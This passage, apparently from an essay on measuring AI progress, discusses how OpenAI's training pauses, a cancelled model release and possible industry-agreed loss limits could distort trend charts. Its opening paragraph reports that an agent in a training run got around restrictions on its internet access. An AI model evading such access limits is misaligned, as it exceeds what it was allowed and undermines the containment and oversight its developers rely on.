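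OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quotes the company as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to training as well. If it does, ordinary pretraining could have continued, since a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. The August pauses concerned RL and may have freed some chips for pretraining.

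Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A cancelled release, unlike a pause in training, can flatten the public trend while the developer's internal models keep improving.

Neither kind of delay is a ceiling, and neither is redirected effort in the usual sense, because OpenAI did not stop training to improve some other measure of performance. The direct effect looks small so far. At 14 index points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point, which is less than the difference between Epoch's own tables for Astra. GPT-6.2 was on OpenAI's graph by November, so either the September pause was short or OpenAI had pretrained the model before the pause.

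Longer delays could be much more misleading. OpenAI published its error figures partly in the hope that developers would agree on common limits, as Altman said openly. If the leading companies agreed not to train any model below a log-perplexity of 0.70, their losses would all level off near that number, even with plenty of chips and money available. On a chart, this would look more like a performance ceiling than anything that happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.
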